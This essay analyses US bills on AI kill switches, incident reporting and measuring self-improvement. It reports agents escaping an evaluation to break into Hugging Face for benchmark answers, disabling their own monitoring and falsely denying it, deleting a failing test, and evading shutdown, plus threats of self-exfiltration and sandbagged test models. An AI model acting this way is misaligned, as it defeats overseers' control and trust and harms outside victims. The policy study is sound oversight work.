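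### What counts as an incident

| | Kill Switch Act, "covered incident" | FRONTIER Act, "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about |
| Loss of control | System pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend | Included, without a definition |
| Deception | System hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Model deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
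| Resisting shutdown | Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful shutdown instruction | Not listed separately |
| Model weights | System gains access to its own weights without permission | Anyone accesses, alters or takes the weights without permission |
| Events during tests | Excluded if the testing is structured | Excluded only for deception that the test was designed to elicit |
| Report due | 15 days | 72 hours |

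Three of the four triggers in the FRONTIER Act require no harm: unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, and deception. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft already did not require actual harm, unlike the state laws, but that it left out deception. The July text added it. Covering harmless incidents is sensible because a model's escape means its developer's controls failed, even if the model then does nothing.

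Defining loss of control is the hard part. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define it, and the Institute for Security and Technology says regulation would need metrics for loss of control that don't yet exist. Without a definition, developers will probably disagree about whether they have to report an agent that briefly exceeded its permissions.

The Kill Switch Act defines loss of control, but far too broadly. Suppose a customer asks an agent to fix a program failing a test, and the agent deletes the test. The agent has pursued a passing result rather than a working program, which is arguably a goal nobody intended. On a popular service this might happen thousands of times a day, and the company would have to report every case. The department can update the Act's definitions of covered companies and technologies each year, but not its definition of covered incidents.

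A better definition would cover any system that acted outside the limits its developer or user set and either affected outsiders or resisted quick correction. It would exclude the deleted test, which the customer could restore, but include an agent that broke into another company, even if the agent stopped when told to.

### How quickly to report, and to whom

Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, had already introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. It would require companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, according to PYMNTS. In the most serious cases, the department would have to tell Congress within 48 hours.

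The Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting deadline is too long for a law that also creates an emergency power, because the department can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Three days is rarely enough to establish a cause, but under the House text the initial report needs little more than the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and developers can amend it later. Congress could combine the two deadlines by requiring a short notice within 72 hours and a fuller account by day 15.

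The government also needs the power to demand information. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security investigate and issue subpoenas, while Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no comparable power for the official who receives its reports. Lau and colleagues report that her reworked version would expand incident reporting, and that the new House caucus on AI safety plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, drawing on members' contacts in industry and intelligence. Those contacts may help Congress understand an incident, but unlike a subpoena, they can't compel anyone to disclose information.

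The other proposals are less specific about incidents. The SAFE AI Act would require reporting, and Cantwell's framework would have developers report loss of control over autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk. Schiff's MONITOR Act relies mainly on federal approval before release, which could keep a model with poor controls off the market but does less about one that its developer is already running internally.

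The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on the networks where agents operate. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, says the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and runs it, monitoring it and revoking its access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents, but the standards would only be guidance for everyone else. A hospital that followed them could cut off an agent without waiting for its developer to notice a problem, although the hospital's inventory of agents might miss one that broke in from outside.

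### The Hugging Face breach and later disclosures

The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a hacking evaluation, and it also got into other outside systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company, the roundup adds. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the agent used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, and was looking for answers to the benchmark it was taking.

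Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July, but it can't have prompted the drafting. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything. This timing may explain why the Act fits the breach so poorly.

The Act's exemption for structured testing might exclude the breach, as might its requirement that the company offer the system to third parties. The department could try to avoid the second problem by relying on GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the unreleased model, if Sol met the revenue test. It would still have to meet the Act's definition of loss of control, which depends on goals. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, and the agent broke into Hugging Face to do well on a hacking test. OpenAI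 could argue that the agent had the intended goal and merely chose unacceptable means. Many AI agent failures are like this, so a definition based on goals will miss some of the worst ones.

The FRONTIER Act would cover the breach much more easily. It applies to unreleased models, and its exemption for tests covers only deception. The act doesn't define loss of control, but OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that an agent breaking into another company was under control. If 21 July was when OpenAI first had good reason to believe its agent was responsible, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 24 July, and the Kill Switch Act, if it applied, by 5 August.

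More cases followed, and by October revelations about agents escaping their developers' control had made AI security a prominent issue in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act would directly fix that delay, because their reporting rules don't require a developer to tell the victim. Congress should add this requirement, since the victim is usually in the best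 position to limit the damage.

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). These cases match the Kill Switch Act's wording about subverting a monitoring mechanism, though the company might reply that the agents thought they had permission. OpenAI suggested that the cause could be "benign" over-persistence. If so, the company could argue that the false denial didn't meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of deception because it didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

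### What an assessor could ask for

A company can claim that it's able to stop a model without ever having tested this. The Kill Switch Act requires the department to verify a shutdown only after an emergency order, so a faulty switch might not be discovered until an emergency. The department's rules could require regular drills to find such faults earlier.

An assessor would start by asking who can order a shutdown. The company should name someone on duty at every hour who can stop the model without the chief executive's approval and who won't be punished for a good-faith false alarm. The assessor would then ask for a list of every place the model runs, including test machines, staff tools, older versions and cloud partners. Staff will forget some, so the assessor should compare the list with records of which chips are in use. The company should also know which customers depend on the model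 for urgent work, how it will warn them and what they will use instead.

Finally, the assessor would time a drill. Suppose Birch, the invented developer with $8 billion in revenue, agrees to stop its latest model across its internal research systems and for 2% of its customers. Those customers would switch to the previous model, so the drill would also test their backup.

| Step | Target | Actual |
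|---|---|---|
| Assessor sends a simulated alert about an agent stealing passwords | – | 10:00 |
| Engineer on call checks the alert and phones the duty officer | 10:10 | 10:06 |
| Duty officer orders a full stop | 10:15 | 10:14 |
| App and programming interface refuse new requests | 10:20 | 10:17 |
| Customers in the drill are using the previous model | 10:25 | 10:23 |
| Last internal copy stops | 10:30 | **12:10** |
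| Cloud partner confirms that its copies have stopped | 10:45 | 10:31 |

At 10:31 Birch's control screen shows that everything has stopped, and the staff think they have passed. The assessor keeps checking the chip records and at 11:52 finds a group of chips still busy. A research team had started 40 agents a week earlier on machines that nobody had added to the list, so the stop command never reached them. Engineers take another 18 minutes to stop the agents by hand.

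The agents kept running for 116 minutes after the order. If each took one action every five seconds, together they took more than 55,000 actions in that time. An assessor who had timed only the command would have recorded that Birch stopped its model successfully.

Birch should make the system refuse to load the model's weights on any machine that isn't on the list, so that a forgotten machine can't run the model. Asking researchers to keep a better list wouldn't be enough. The Kill Switch Act doesn't treat a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for an honest mistake, as long as the assessor repeats the drill before accepting the fix.

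### Escaped copies

A shutdown may come too late if a model has already copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control. In *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, Yona doubts that anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system once it had escaped. Amodei's warning makes the problem look urgent. CNA reports that in September he said he worried that agents working together might seize the whole internet in as little as six months to a year.

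The strongest objection to relying on a kill switch is that Birch could pass every drill and still have no way to stop a copy on a stolen server. The Act's emergency orders go to the company that operates the covered system, so they wouldn't reach the server's owner either. If the server were abroad, the United States would need another government's help. Cantwell has proposed a secure channel with China for incidents of this kind, modeled on the Cold War "red phone".

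To escape in this way, though, a model has to get access to its own weights, move a very large file out of the company's network and find enough suitable chips to run on. The developer can make each step harder and watch for attempts. The Kill Switch Act rightly treats a system's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, even if no copy leaves the network. This objection is a good reason to combine the shutdown duty with strict security for weights and limits on what agents can reach. The duty is still worth keeping, because an agent can do a lot of damage while running on its developer's own machines.

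The Act doesn't explain how a company could comply if it both sells a hosted service and publishes the same model's weights. It only requires the department, when updating the definitions, to consider how a developer makes weights available. If the rules covered only the hosted service, the company would pass even though anyone could keep running downloaded copies. The rules should at least require the company to show before release that it won't need to recall the model.

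### Control of the switch

Hackers or a disgruntled employee might also use the shutdown mechanism to disable a service that millions of people need. But any company that runs a hosted model can already turn it off, so the Act would add less risk than this objection implies. Companies can require two people to approve a full shutdown and keep the controls off the networks that their agents use, which also makes it harder for a model to interfere. The Act lets the government issue orders but gives it no direct control over the shutdown mechanism, so hackers who broke into the department couldn't stop a model directly.

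Foreign governments worry that an order from Washington could cut off the American models they depend on. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. A law that let an order apply only to the affected country or use might reassure these governments somewhat, but one that wants to be sure of keeping a service will still look for an alternative outside American control.

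### Customers who depend on the model

A sudden shutdown could hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. A hospital might use a model to sort urgent test results, or a utility might use one to manage repairs after a storm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses in general.

A federal order has already tested a developer's ability to cut off access to its models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July. With better controls, most customers could have kept using them.

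Supporters of the Act argue that reliable controls will help AI spread. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The comparison fits a graduated response better than a full shutdown.

The Act partly provides for this. The department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and it may require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. But when the Secretary issues an emergency order, the response only has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The text doesn't mention the harm the shutdown would do. Congress should require the Secretary to weigh that harm too, and to let essential services continue on a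 safe alternative where one exists.

An earlier version of a stopped model isn't always a safe replacement, because it may have the same flaw. Hospitals and utilities therefore need a way to work without either version, if only for a few days, and they should practice using it. They need this whether or not Congress passes the Act, since a cyberattack or an ordinary outage could also take a model offline without warning.

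## Defining and measuring AI self-improvement

A company that can shut its models down may still let them do most of the work of building the next ones. Bills and press releases call this recursive self-improvement, but they and the companies use the term for very different practices. Some count any help from AI in improving a model, while others count only fully autonomous improvement, according to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Every frontier developer has been doing it for years under the broad definition but none has under the narrow one, so a law that left the term undefined could cover all of them or none.

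### From coding help to a closed loop

Suppose a company wants its next model to learn more from the same amount of text. In *coding assistance*, a researcher decides to show the model the text in a new order, and an AI model writes the program. In *delegated experiments*, the researcher picks ten orders, and the AI tests them all, fixes whatever breaks and reports which worked best. In *AI-led research*, the researcher asks only for a better way to train, and the AI decides which ideas to pursue and when to drop them. In a *closed loop*, the AI also trains its own successor, which then starts work on the next model, and no person approves any step.

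AI coding assistance is routine. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

The leading companies now also routinely delegate experiments to AI. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In April, Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. OpenAI announced in September that it had built a "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

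AI has led research in limited trials. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

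In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed closed loop, meaning a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Companies don't have to disclose such a system, so the finding is limited evidence that none exists.

In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak recursion" from "strong recursion". In weak recursion, a technology helps make more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make iron. In strong recursion, it autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. He supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development,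 but he opposes banning weak recursion, partly because safety research also depends on AI.

That line is sensible for a ban but too coarse for monitoring, because a company could go from coding assistance to AI-led research without crossing it. In December, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology asked in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can assist one team and run another team's research. A statute could distinguish configurations by who chose the research question, whether the model can start a training run by itself, and whether a person reads the results before the next step.

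It should also cover who decides what counts as an improvement. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain says in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", so that models a few generations later could be very different from the first. A company that lets a model choose the tests for its successor arguably gives up more control than one that lets the model write all of its successor's code.

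Some of the danger arises well before self-improvement becomes a closed loop. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems doing research inside a company have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who hacked one of these systems could subtly influence the models it helps to build.

### Why the loop might speed up, and what could slow it

If a better model is also a better AI researcher, each generation could shorten the wait for the next. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the last. The second would take four months and the third about 2.7, and the total would never exceed 18 months, no matter how many generations followed. This arithmetic is why people talk about an intelligence explosion, although nobody expects the series to continue forever.

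The number of researchers matters as well as their speed. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, thinks only a few dozen top people may be behind today's biggest innovations, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A company with an AI system as good as these people could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Research based on interviews with AI researchers put the possible speedup at two to 20 times.

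The main limits on the loop could be computing power, the time experiments take, and research judgement. Suppose the first generation takes six months, with three spent on thinking and programming and three on experiments and training runs that have to wait for chips. If each generation doubles the speed of only the thinking and programming, the next three take 4.5, 3.75 and about 3.4 months, and none can take less than three. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimated a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering but only a 1.15- to 1.2-fold speedup in overall AI progress, because engineering is one part of the labor, and labor is one input alongside computing power and data.

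The three-month minimum could fall if the models found ways to get as much information from smaller experiments. METR looked for bottlenecks in Anthropic's internal data this autumn and saw no evidence of any that would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

Research judgement is the hardest of the three to assess. Anthropic concedes that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, but argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic also selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models what to do next at each one. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64%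 in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the improvement between models is more informative than either score.

### Measures of who does the work

Regulators could use several measures, each of which a company could distort without an outright lie.

| Measure | What a regulator would need to see | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code | Records of who or what wrote each change | Let staff submit the model's code as their own |
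| AI's share of research | The list of tasks and the rule for counting them | Split tasks up, or add a token human step |
| Staff estimates of speedup | The questions and all the answers | Choose who answers and how to word the question |
| Tests of research ability | The model before release, and a problem it hasn't seen | Supply a version trained to do badly |
| Trend in test scores | Scores of unreleased models | Choose the tests and the baseline period |
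| Pretraining loss | Every company's score on the same secret text | Put more effort into later stages of training |
| Company's own threshold | The evidence without redactions | Word the threshold vaguely, or revise it |

The share of code written by models is the easiest measure to observe and probably the least useful. Once it nears 100%, it can barely rise, however much more of the research the models take over. Counting lines of code doesn't help much either. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

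Anthropic's figures for the share of its model research and development that Claude leads are closer to what a regulator wants to know. That share rose from about 0% in January 2026 to 3% in March and 26% in August. According to Mint, Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. People could still be choosing every task and checking every result even if the share reached 100%, so 26% doesn't mean that Anthropic is a quarter of the way to a closed loop.

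The definition leaves a lot of room for judgment, since somebody has to decide what a task is and how much of it counts as "most". A company about to sell shares might want to report a high figure, while one that would face new duties at 30% would prefer to report a figure below that. The figure also changes so quickly that an annual report would be out of date by the time it arrived.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the company as a whole had sped up far less.

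Anthropic nevertheless based its conclusion about the risk from automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because by February its models had outgrown most of its tests for it, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

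A controlled trial, in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without, should be much better. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes such trials as increasingly unreliable because developers decline to take part. If the developers who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it, the trial will underestimate AI's effect.

### Tests of research ability

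A regulator could instead test what a model can do. A benchmark called CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had close to perfect scores 15 months later, according to Anthropic.

A government laboratory could run a test like this without relying on the company's figures. But such tests soon stop being useful, and reproducing a result is much easier than finding a new one. To test for original research, a regulator would need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries, which would most likely come from the companies it regulates.

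A company's research can speed up a lot when people supply all the ideas and AI models do the rest. A low score on a test of original research therefore wouldn't mean that AI was having little effect.

Another common test measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a person. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, but METR's tasks can barely measure the latest models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests overstate what models can do, because they use tasks a computer can score and real work is messier. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks on real work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete internally with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Regulators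 should therefore ask companies for results on their real work, which Anthropic hasn't published in the same detail.

### Measures of speed

If AI is meaningfully improving itself, AI progress should accelerate. The best attempt to check this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

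The estimate rests partly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. A regulator without access to internal models would also see only the released ones.

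METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Ball replies that Anthropic also runs its models on far more computing power than before, so the acceleration partly reflects spending. He also suspects that people usually specify the "well-specified tasks".

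Progress can also accelerate without any self-improvement. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because developers had learned to train models that reason at length before answering. A measure of speed therefore has to come with evidence about the cause, but the public can't see most of that evidence at Anthropic, which redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a government agency that can keep it confidential.

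OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed *pretraining loss* as a measure that doesn't depend on a choice of tests. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training, so a lower number is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next fragment of text was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options, compared with at most about 2.2 for the latest models.

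Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. A LessWrong user, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation than AI speeding up research, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. The loss figures alone can't show which explanation is right, so the change should not be read as a sevenfold effect of AI on research.

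The measure also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the difference coming from later training. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's loss curve in response to Pachocki's, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) he considers loss more useful for research than as a basis for limits.

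No one can yet compare the two companies either. OpenAI measures its loss on a small sample of its own code, and differences in how models split up text also change the score, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A regulator could partly fix this by keeping a secret collection of text, running every company's model on it and adjusting for how each model splits the text. Its staff would have to run these tests inside the companies, on models straight out of pretraining.

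### The companies' own thresholds

The companies' safety frameworks already set levels of self-improvement that should trigger extra precautions, but they describe different dangers. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI warned of a system that improves itself and so becomes able to improve itself further. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was about the misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

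Anthropic's wording requires a judgement about both how much the pace has increased and how much of the increase is due to AI. If the threshold were a doubling of the pace due to AI alone, the company would be just under it on METR's central estimates, because the pace has doubled but AI accounts for only about 80% of the increase. Both numbers are uncertain enough that the company could as easily be well over the threshold.

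METR disagreed in part with Anthropic's assessment of its own models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

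Ball reports that a few days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. The statement was in a filing for its planned share sale, and federal law punishes misleading statements in such filings. Securities law has thus produced a clearer public warning from the company than any AI law has, but it protects investors and does nothing about a developer that stays private.

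Pachocki expects that company frameworks like these may have to become widely mandated standards, with outside auditors or governments involved (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). Congress couldn't simply copy the existing thresholds into law, because the same evidence would show that one company had crossed its threshold and another had not.

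### If nobody can measure it

With so many flawed measures, a duty to control self-improvement may be impossible to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology argues in its markup of OpenAI's blueprint that an obligation to monitor RSI can't bind anyone until there is an agreed way to measure it. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to measure. The Institute has since started its own project on the subject with an $875,000 grant, and it notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring.

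The objection is right about numerical triggers, and this is a serious problem for some of the proposed speed limits. If a law imposed new duties on any company whose progress had doubled in speed, a court could not tell from METR's range of 1.3 to 3 whether Anthropic was covered, even though METR had far better access than most regulators get.

That problem is much smaller for a law that begins with reporting. Representatives George Whitesides (D-Calif.) and Pat Harrigan (R-N.C.) introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act the month after the Hugging Face breach. The bill has three main provisions, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office. CAISI would track how well AI systems research and develop later models. Federal evaluators could request a company's internal figures on AI-driven development, including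 its estimates of how much work is done without human review and the methods behind those estimates. Federal tests before release would have to cover a model's ability to do AI research by itself.

None of this requires an agreed definition of RSI. Asking companies for their methods as well as their estimates is particularly sensible, because an agency that sees how five companies count can develop a common method. Asking about work done "without human review" is also better than asking about authorship, though companies could count work as reviewed after very little review. An engineer who approves 300 changes in an eight-hour day averages 96 seconds on each. CAISI should ask how long the reviews took and how many changes the reviewers rejected.

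The bill's main weakness is that it relies on testing agreements that companies enter voluntarily. Its authority to request figures isn't much use if a company can refuse or leave the agreement. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which includes disclosure and audits on self-improvement, might be a better place for the same questions if its text makes the answers compulsory.

Congress would also have to specify what a report must include. Sarma and colleagues list what nobody now reports systematically: how much of the work is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Computing power is probably the best place to start, because companies already keep records of which jobs run on their chips, and an assessor can compare those records with the report. Tracing an idea to a person or a model is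 much harder when they worked it out together.

The Institute for Security and Technology calls transparency the part of OpenAI's blueprint that Congress could set up soonest. It wants rules on what the reports must contain, when they are due, where they are filed and who settles disputes over redactions. It also wants a confidential, unredacted version of each report, and METR's experience at Anthropic is a strong argument for that.

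Someone also has to check the figures. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball compares AI companies' disclosures to an unaudited Walmart income statement. He wrote it soon after OpenAI said an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build the finished model. He opposed binding safety standards at that point because he doubted that officials could design good ones, and preferred private expert bodies to verify the companies' claims. The Walmart comparison is a good one, though he advises organizations of this kind and owns a small stake in an AI insurance startup. He also concedes that such bodies could become too friendly with the industry or merely check boxes.

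Some duties could apply immediately because they depend on who gave permission rather than on how fast research is going. A law could require a named person to approve the research agenda and every large training run, and forbid giving a model the credentials to start such a run on its own. An inspector could check both from the company's records. The person might approve whatever the model recommended, so the inspector should also ask for examples of proposals the person rejected.

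## Limiting the speed of AI self-improvement

Even without a precise measure of self-improvement, Congress could try to slow it down. In June 2026, Anthropic floated "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development, according to Scientific American, and said the leading companies would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

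The statement called only for the ability to slow down, so people who saw no need for a slowdown yet could still sign it. It is good evidence that many people in the industry want that ability, but not that they agree on when to use it.

In September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to let in outside evaluators and agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made that difficult, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, but Trump refused, Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei first gave a figure for a speed limit on 30 November.

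### Waiting periods

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists a speed limit among five principles for legislation. Under the proposal, as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps AI self-improvement from getting out of control and gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

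Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Safety and security research is exempt. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The effect of a wait depends on how long a company takes to build each generation of models. If the company can't start building the next model without using the newest one, each generation takes the building time plus the wait, and the number of generations in a year is 365 divided by that sum in days. The figures below use invented building times and a wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range.

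| Time to build one generation | Generations a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |

A waiting period slows self-improvement most when each generation is quick to build. A 75-day wait cuts the number of generations by 56% if each takes 60 days to build, and by 88% if each takes 10. Even if building took no time, a company would get fewer than five generations a year. The best feature of a waiting period is that it takes effect without a regulator having to notice that research has sped up. The 14-day wait is much weaker, since it would allow up to 26 generations a year.

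Häggström makes a similar calculation. If there were six generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while 75-day waits would add 450 days, or about 15 months. The longer wait also leaves time to learn something about each model. METR needed 11 weeks to assess the pace of research at Anthropic, which would be impossible in 14 days.

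A required wait between model generations limits how many there are, but not how much each improves on the last. A company limited to four or five models a year would want each to be as big an improvement as possible, and big jumps are harder to prepare for than small ones.

### Ways around the wait

A company may not need its newest model to start the next build. Suppose each build takes 60 days and the wait is 75 days. If the company starts a new build as soon as it finishes a model, it can use the model before that one for most of the build. If the older model is nearly as helpful, the company still produces about six generations a year. With 10-day builds, the best model it could use would be seven or eight generations behind its newest. A model that old probably couldn't sustain 10-day builds, so the wait would still slow a fast loop, but by less than the table suggests.

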